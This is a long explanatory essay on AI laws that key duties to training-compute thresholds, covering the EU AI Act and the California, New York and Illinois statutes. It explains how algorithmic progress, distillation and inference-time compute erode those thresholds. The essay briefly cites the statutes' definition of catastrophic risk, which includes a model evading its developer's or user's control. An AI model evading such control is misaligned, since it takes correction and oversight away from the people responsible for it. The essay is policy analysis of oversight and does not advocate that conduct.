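# How Engineering Change Blurs the Legal Categories of AI

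## How AI laws sort systems, and how a category can stop working

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually impose duties only on certain categories, such as very large models or software that ranks job applicants. A trigger is the fact that brings a system or a company under a duty. For the most powerful models, the usual trigger is the amount of computation used to make them, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws with this kind of trigger. But engineers keep changing how they build AI, so a line that separated dangerous systems from harmless ones reasonably well when the law was drafted may separate them badly three years later, even if the law hasn't changed. The legal definitions refer to particular steps in making a model, so those steps come first.

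### How developers make and run a model

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word). The model predicts each next token, and the training software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

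A pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but is awkward to use, so developers train it further. Fine-tuning trains it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

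After training, the weights stay fixed while the model runs. The model takes in a user's text and produces one token, the software appends that token to the text, and the cycle repeats. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, and closed if the developer keeps them and sells access through a service. Most people use either kind through an application, which is a product built around one or more models. Applications often include a scaffold, a layer of software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

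The unit for counting all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. (Engineers also use nearly the same letters for operations per second, which is a speed. The laws on models count a total.) Two rules of thumb give the totals for a language model with N parameters:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × number of training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token processed when the model runs

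The 2 is there because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Training takes more arithmetic because the computer must also work backwards from the error to find how each weight contributed to it. This takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running the model, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. In many recent models, only some of the weights are active for a given token, and N then counts only those. The training formula fits pretraining well but reinforcement learning less well, because the compute used in reinforcement learning depends on how many attempts the developer has the model make.

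Pretraining a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A 1,000-token answer takes only about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, but once users have run 45 trillion tokens through the model, they will have used as much compute as pretraining did. None of the laws below counts the compute spent running a model towards its threshold.

### What triggers duties now

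The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Act uses "AI system" for roughly what engineers call an application. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address how general it has to be. The heaviest model duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, a model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

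The American state laws start instead from the foundation model, which is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model", and the count includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer", with additional obligations, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy both thresholds, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison, calls the definitions materially identical across the three states.

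| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model above 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk), or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Heavier tier: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
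| New York RAISE Act | Same two numbers | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; heavier tier also registers with the state | Signed 19 December 2025, amended in 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two numbers | As New York; heavier tier also pays for a yearly independent audit | Signed in July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
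| US Executive Order 14110 | Model above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences; also very large computing clusters | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government | Issued 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |

The example model from above, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, lands in the EU's top tier and outside all three state laws.

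The revenue line in the second tier determines which frontier developers face civil penalties. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, only large frontier developers face these penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A small company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report but is not subject to the penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other companies' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers.

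The main recent change in Europe is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act that was signed on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards the rules depend on. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety law. The 10^25 presumption kept its 2024 wording. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand access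 to a model for testing, fine its provider (the party that EU law holds responsible for it) up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn.

The 2023 order's compute triggers no longer apply at the US federal level. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the whole order on President Trump's first day back in office. Trump later ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but as of June 2026, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign that the administration had taken any state to court.

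### Why legislators use a proxy

The three state laws address "catastrophic risk," meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A regulator cannot determine the chance of such an incident by looking at a planned model. Even when the model is finished, testing it takes time and skill, and experts can disagree about what the results mean. Legislators therefore use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk.

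Training compute is attractive as a legal threshold mainly because developers can calculate it months before training ends. They choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so they can work out with one multiplication whether the law will apply. SB 53 relies on this, and its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Similarly, European providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing a model in the top tier.

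Compute is also hard to hide, since it takes chips, buildings and electricity. The 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered any cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would need 10^6 seconds, about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs get well under the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. Either way, an inspector who knew about the cluster would know which models its owner could make. California has written these preferences into law. When its Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

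Compute also served as a proxy for money. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and uses an estimate that training one at that scale cost tens of millions of euros. Only a handful of companies made such models, so the threshold spared small firms without mentioning them. The states' $500 million threshold spares small firms explicitly. It is also a proxy, for the ability to bear the cost of compliance, and does not measure what a model can do.

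Every proxy produces two kinds of error. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that lack the feature it is meant to catch, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that have it. As an example of the first, California requires the same transparency report from a developer who uses 2 × 10^26 operations on badly chosen data and ends up with a mediocre model as from the developer of the best model in the world. The 2023 order set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for other models, evidently out of concern about the second kind of error. It would have required a report on a biological model trained with 10^24 operations, which none of the three state laws does. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, since a lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones.

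Legislators can accept such mistakes knowingly. In the findings that open SB 53, California states the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" but concedes that models from those companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. How much a mistake matters depends on how the law uses the proxy. In the EU, compute raises a presumption, and the Commission can still designate an equally capable model that used less compute. In the three states, compute is the definition, so a model at 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law, whatever it can do, until the legislature changes the statute.

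### Three ways a category fails

A category can misclassify some systems and still be a good one. It stops working when engineering change pushes the errors well past what lawmakers had accepted, which can happen in three different ways.

The proxy may stop tracking the risk. Suppose better training methods let a developer use 3 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 3 × 10^26 a few years earlier. The new model is as dangerous as the old one but falls outside all three state laws. The measurement is still accurate, but the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. European legislators anticipated this in Article 51, which lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for the Commission to amend the threshold. If the drift is steady and compute still ranks models in about the right order, updating the threshold may be enough to fix the rule.

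The activity may instead move to the unregulated side of the line. New York nearly regulated one such case, distillation. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. That version covered smaller models distilled from larger ones if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's, which removed the distillation clause. A company can now train a small model on a frontier model's outputs, obtain a good part of its ability, and stay far below the 10^26 threshold. It may do this simply because small models are cheaper to run and there is a market for them. Compute may still be as good a guide as before to what models trained from scratch can do, but some capable models are no longer made that way. Lowering the threshold far enough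 to include them would also cover a great many harmless models.

A single system may also fall on both sides of a line. A company might sell a general assistant that runs on its own model. Under the EU Act, the model is a general-purpose AI model and the assistant is an AI system, so one product involves two sets of rules. One customer might use the assistant to rank job applicants, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, while another uses it to plan dinners. Even if every measurement is exact, it takes a legal argument to settle which duties apply and whether they fall on the company or the customer. The Commission can already enforce the rules for the model, but those for ranking applicants do not apply until December 2027.

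## Training compute as a measure of capability

Training compute became the usual trigger because of an empirical regularity called a scaling law. Loss is a number for how badly a model predicts text, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes how it falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. The relation is a power law:

L ≈ a × C^(−α)

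The equation L = aC^(−α) relates a model's loss, L, to its training compute, C, where a and α are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If α is 0.05, for example, the loss drops by about 11% whether the developer goes from 10^22 to 10^23 operations or from 10^25 to 10^26. A legislator could therefore expect a compute threshold set at some power of ten to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

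A law about catastrophic risk also needs loss to track what a model can do, and loss predicts capability less reliably than compute predicts loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, cites GPT-3, a 2020 language model from the American company OpenAI. Early versions got almost no arithmetic problems right, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, under which a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores the same as one that gets none. The article replies that such marking is often appropriate, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. Either way, the smooth loss curve cannot be used to predict how much compute a particular dangerous ability will take. Nobody could have derived the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP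 from a scaling law, and both were round numbers near or above the largest training runs of 2023.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as a regulatory trigger when the European and American thresholds were both new. They call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, and they accept that testing a model's capabilities would be a better guide. But they argue that a first filter has to work early and with little effort, which compute does, and that the companies that rent out chips can check the total without learning the developer's secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold, using the same algorithms, also gets a weaker and probably less dangerous model.

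Heim and Koessler proposed using the compute filter to identify models that might be dangerous and to make their developers pay for tests to find out. In their view, the test results should determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs, and most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on compute at all.

They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, although they cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The EU and California count the later stages too, and recent evidence supports that choice. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the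 same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test configurations differed, so a three-point gap may mean nothing, but those differences are less likely to explain o3's 12-point lead.

### How better algorithms undercut a fixed line

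The argument about evasion depends on the words "with the same algorithms". But algorithms keep improving. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. A model that takes C operations today will take C / g^t after t years. A developer can match today's threshold model with a tenth of the compute once g^t = 10, which happens after

t = ln 10 / ln g years.

Published values of g range from about 3 to 60. The last column applies them to the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025.

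| Fall in required compute per year (g) | Time until a tenth is enough | Compute needed in December 2026 to match a 10^26 model of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 15 months | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 60 | 7 months | 8 × 10^23 |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives both ends of the range, citing two works by Anson Ho, one of them with colleagues, and one by Aaron Scher. The low figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho's team at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. It is close to the law journal article's estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, g is about 2.5 and the tenfold fall takes 30 months. The high figure comes from Scher's 2025 work and measures how fast later models catch up with a capability that an earlier model has reached.

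The middle figure, about sixfold a year, is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and most benchmarks are useful only for a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. To compare models across a longer period, the researchers placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that

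score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is now the model's capability (not its compute), D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. No model has to take every test, because models that took several tests link the easy ones to the hard ones. Once an old model and a new one sit at the same height on the scale, the difference in their training compute is a measure of algorithmic progress.

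Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for capability is a simplification. Some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the scale predicted and worse on one that involved images. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know how fast the compute needed for hacking is falling, which may differ from the sixfold fall for average ability.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things and cover different periods. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, so it left out most of what reinforcement learning adds. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it covers as in the two years before, with the change around April 2024. Bigger budgets could explain some of this acceleration, but a study whose data stop in 2023 would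 miss all of it.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many innovations help more in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a design that activates only some of the weights reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If real innovations behave like this, small experiments understate how fast a legal threshold at 10^26 FLOP is becoming a worse measure of capability. Efficiency is also unlikely to improve at the same pace for models trained with much less compute.

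The sixtyfold rate can't have held for long. The 10^26 FLOP threshold first entered American policy in October 2023. After three years of sixtyfold annual progress, matching a 10^26 model built with the methods of that time would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, enough to train a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. It is hard to believe that such a small model could match it. The rate is more plausible for short periods in which followers copy a leader. But even the slowest rate in the table undermines the 2023 threshold, since threefold annual progress over the same period would reduce the compute needed to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold.

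Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argues that when a dangerous model takes less compute to train, a developer can use a smaller cluster, which inspectors are less likely to know about. Lowering the threshold is then not enough, because someone also has to find the smaller clusters. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, Barnett expects that governing AI through compute would be infeasible.

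### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outside researchers mostly have to guess the compute behind closed models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led one of the early studies of scaling laws, gave them something firmer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude have typically been too high. (The post was a reply to an OpenAI proposal to limit models by their pretraining loss.)

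The same day, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that better algorithms explain a large part of the recent gains, the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If the figure had covered only pretraining, it would have left open whether the models were below SB 53's legal threshold.

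Outside estimates can be far off, as one reply to that post illustrates. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models started from a pretraining run of 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov reworked the estimate with about half as many chips. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models more than for older ones, they have also underestimated algorithmic progress, because they attributed to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms.

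Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot tell which ones were under 10^26 or by how much. Nesov guesses that several Opus models were, and that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's most capable line, were above it. Anthropic has not published its accounting method either. A developer has to decide what to count when it uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, or continues from a half-trained version of an earlier model. A recital of the EU Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes the generation of synthetic data in the total. California's SB 53 does not mention it, so the same model could have different totals under the two laws.

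Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory runs many experiments for each model it releases, and SB 53 does not count the experiments in which researchers learned to train a model with less compute. A company can therefore use more compute every year while its models stay below the law's threshold.

### What follows under SB 53

The disclosure does not show that Anthropic is outside SB 53. "Most" allows for a model above 10^26, and one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. The effect on its other models is less clear, because some duties apply to the company and others only to its frontier models. For example, according to the copy of the bill at the law firm Sidley, large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, but not of their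 other models.

In the table's example, a large company has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then releases another trained with 8 × 10^25.

| Duty under SB 53 | What brings it into play | Effect on the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | No report required |
| Incident report within 15 days | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | No report required |
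| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments (large developers) | Release or internal use of a frontier model | No summary required |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Being a large frontier developer; the framework must address its frontier models | The framework exists but need not cover this model |
| Whistleblower protection | Being a frontier developer | The company's duties to its staff continue |

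So the company remains a frontier developer, with a framework on its website and penalties if it breaks the rules. But it could release the smaller model without any of the documents that the statute requires for the older one, even if the smaller model is better. It could still publish them voluntarily. Suppose a second company learns the same methods and has never trained anything above 8 × 10^25. It is not a frontier developer, and none of the rows applies to it, even if its model is equally capable and its revenue is in the billions. The New York and Illinois laws will have the same gap.

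The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP works better. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP used eight times that amount, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that any leading Claude model was below the threshold.

### Growing budgets push ordinary models over the line

Europe has more reason to worry that its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations will cover models well behind the frontier than that it will miss capable ones. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer whose compute budget is always a hundredth of the leader's reaches any fixed threshold 3.3 years (ln 100 / ln 4) after the leader. OpenAI's GPT-4, the first model that Epoch AI places above 10^25, came out in March 2023, so by this arithmetic developers with a hundredth of the leading budget began to reach the threshold in mid-2026.

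The number of models above 10^25 grew quickly, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Both the count and the forecast rely on public estimates of compute, which is a problem if Kaplan is right that these tend to be too high. The problem is worse at the 10^26 threshold. For example, a model that outsiders put at 3 × 10^26 but that actually took 8 × 10^25 would still be above the European threshold of 10^25, but not the American one of 10^26.

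Whether a rule that covers 200 models is over-inclusive depends on the purpose of the threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 is ordinary next to that year's best models, but better algorithms probably make it more capable than a model trained with the same amount of compute was when the EU adopted its Act. If legislators were worried about a fixed level of ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the rule covers more models because more of them have reached that level. Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold only if experience showed that the models just above it posed little risk, or if compliance and supervision became too burdensome as less wealthy developers crossed it.

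The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Those models keep improving while the compute threshold stays fixed, so a growing number of models are presumed to have high-impact capabilities without meeting the definition. California's definition of catastrophic risk contains no such comparison, and a better model from a rival does not make an existing model safer. The European threshold therefore becomes less accurate mainly because compute budgets grow, whereas the main problem for California's is algorithmic progress.

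### Whether a filter has to measure risk

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer much of this by arguing that a filter need not measure risk, so long as it picks out the models worth a closer look. The law journal article likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, paired with some mechanism for updating it. On this view, it hardly matters that compute ranks two particular models in the wrong order, since later tests will correct the ranking.

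The reply works only for false positives. If the filter flags a harmless model, the next stage can release it after some paperwork and testing. The EU has such a stage, because a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. A hundred ordinary models over the threshold would burden their providers and the Commission's staff, but the design can cope with them. A dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches the next stage. Heim and Koessler intended the filter to help regulators decide where to look, but algorithmic progress produces the kind of models it misses.

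The European Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold is a partial remedy. California has no equivalent, which is a problem for SB 53 because, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, the statute is meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. The findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) call timely incident reports essential for alerting authorities to emerging risks. If some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below the threshold, the state will collect evidence from a sample that excludes them, and it may not know which ones are missing.

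How serious this is depends on facts that Anthropic has not released. Nesov describes a case in which the threshold would still be useful. If Claude Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a rival would still need about 10^26 to match it. The threshold would then cover the strongest models and miss the ones just behind them. This might be tolerable while the only consequence of missing a model is that its developer doesn't file a report. But California is considering much heavier duties. The recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order a dangerous model shut down. If the legislature adopted these and kept the threshold at 10^26, a model trained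 with 8 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from the testing and the shutdown power as well as the reporting.

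## Training compute and inference compute

Every threshold described so far counts the operations used to train a model but not those used to run it. This mattered less when legislators chose the thresholds, because running a model for longer did little to improve its answers. Developers have since learned to get better results on hard problems by letting a finished model compute for longer with the same weights, which adds nothing to the training compute that the thresholds measure.

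### How a model uses extra computation

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to have the model write out its working before it answers. Each token takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a model that answers immediately can do very little computation on the problem. When it writes out its working, each step becomes input for the next, and the model can correct earlier mistakes. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of working before a 200-token answer uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that gives only the answer.

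Another method is to make many attempts and choose among them. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a hundred independent attempts give it an 87% chance of solving it at least once. The real gain is smaller, because a model that misreads a problem once will often misread it again. Someone also has to recognise the right attempt, which is easy for a program that can be tested but hard for legal advice.

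Agents use the most compute. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. A long run lets it explore, test its work and recover from errors.

### What happens when testers raise the cap

Testers usually stop an agent after it has used a set number of tokens. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much capability testers miss because of these caps. For *More compute, more capability*, its researchers ran leading models with a range of token budgets, on tasks from hacking to healthcare.

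| Test | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro) | Raised from 1 million to 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Raised from 1 million to as much as 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 10 million or more | About 8% of tasks solved only at these budgets, some needing 50 million |
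| "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours | At least 30 million | No model finished with less |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | Raised beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

The institute also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the hacking tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent can fail them because it ran out of tokens.

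Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Among models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Still, a regulator who relied on tests with a low token cap would have underestimated both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

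### A model below both thresholds

Take a model with 10^11 active parameters, trained on 10^13 tokens. By the rule of thumb for training, it cost

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 60% of the EU's threshold and 6% of California's. Generating one token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so generating 3 × 10^13 tokens costs another 6 × 10^24. The size of the model cancels out of this comparison. Any model has used as much compute in running as in pretraining once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The legal total for this one stays at 6 × 10^24 FLOP however long people run it.

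Adding the two figures together would not give a better threshold, because capability depends on the compute spent on a single task. Those 3 × 10^13 tokens could be 30 billion short answers to everyday questions, which would show that the model is popular. They could also be 600,000 agent runs of 50 million tokens each, but one such run takes only 10^19 FLOP, a 600,000th of the training compute.

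Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rough exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = those of pretraining + 0.7 × those of inference.

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model in the example would need about 56 times the usual inference compute to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP. If its normal answer takes 1,000 tokens, it would need about 56,000.

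The 0.7 figure is a midpoint. The studies Ord relies on, from 2021 and 2023, estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth between half and one order of magnitude of pretraining compute, so the multiple could be anywhere from 17 to 280. Those studies also predate reasoning models. The rule fails where performance levels off, which with many techniques happens after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

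### How training and inference merge

The distinction between making a model and running it has also become less clear during development. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own practice attempts by inference, as it would generate answers for a customer. With N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the total compute. But the model learns little from attempts at problems it always or never solves. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, each generated token takes an average of 2N + 0.6N operations, and generation makes up 77% of the total.

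Reinforcement learning once used too little compute for this to matter. According to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. By the time of the article, the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months. That rate could not last long, because reasoning training would soon have used the whole compute budget. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

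Models also generate training material for other models. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining budget, and calls this a fairly extreme case. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

The article objects to compute thresholds mainly because a simple sum counts all these operations equally. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more compute to train than GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Yet o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard competition mathematics, compared with 50%, partly because it also reasons for longer when it answers. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The article also objects that the sums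 leave out work such as training reward models, which score a model's practice attempts, and that no count of training compute reflects the tools and inference budget a model gets in use.

### What the two laws count

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, published in January 2025, that the EU threshold might miss what makes reasoning models capable unless regulators interpreted "cumulative compute" quite broadly. Six months later, the European Commission (2025) adopted a broad interpretation in its guidelines, but only for work done in training. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and an annex gives examples. California's statute, in the copy kept by AGORA, has only one sentence on what to count.

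| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusting weights in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning | Probably; the general rule fits, but the annex does not name them | Probably; the statute does not say which parts of reinforcement learning it means |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes | Not mentioned |
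| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | No | Not mentioned |
| Running a reward model to score attempts | Unclear | Unclear |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | No | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | No | No |

These choices can decide whether a model is in the top tier. Suppose the developer of the model above has it generate 10^13 tokens of practice attempts and trains it on a tenth of them. Generation adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and learning adds 0.6 × 10^24. Suppose also that a larger private model, with 2 × 10^11 active parameters, generated 10^13 tokens of candidate text for the pretraining data, which took another 4 × 10^24. The total is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. A developer who counted only pretraining and weight updates would report 6.6 × 10^24 and stay below it. The difference is far larger than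 the 30% error the guidelines allow in the estimate.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the compute total because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Read literally, this rule also lets a company publish a dataset generated by its own models and leave the compute used to produce it out of its total.

Customer conversations are harder to classify. A company might train its next model on answers its current model gave to paying users. Under the annex, providers should count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, which suggests that the computation used to generate these answers counts. But the recital behind the annex refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and the company generated the answers to serve its customers. If it reused all 3 × 10^13 tokens from the example, whether 6 × 10^24 FLOP counted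 toward the next model's training compute would depend on which reading is right.

Under the EU's guidelines, a provider that estimates a model's training compute at below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life, including any further training after release. A model can therefore enter the top tier months after people start using it.

### Ord's two scenarios

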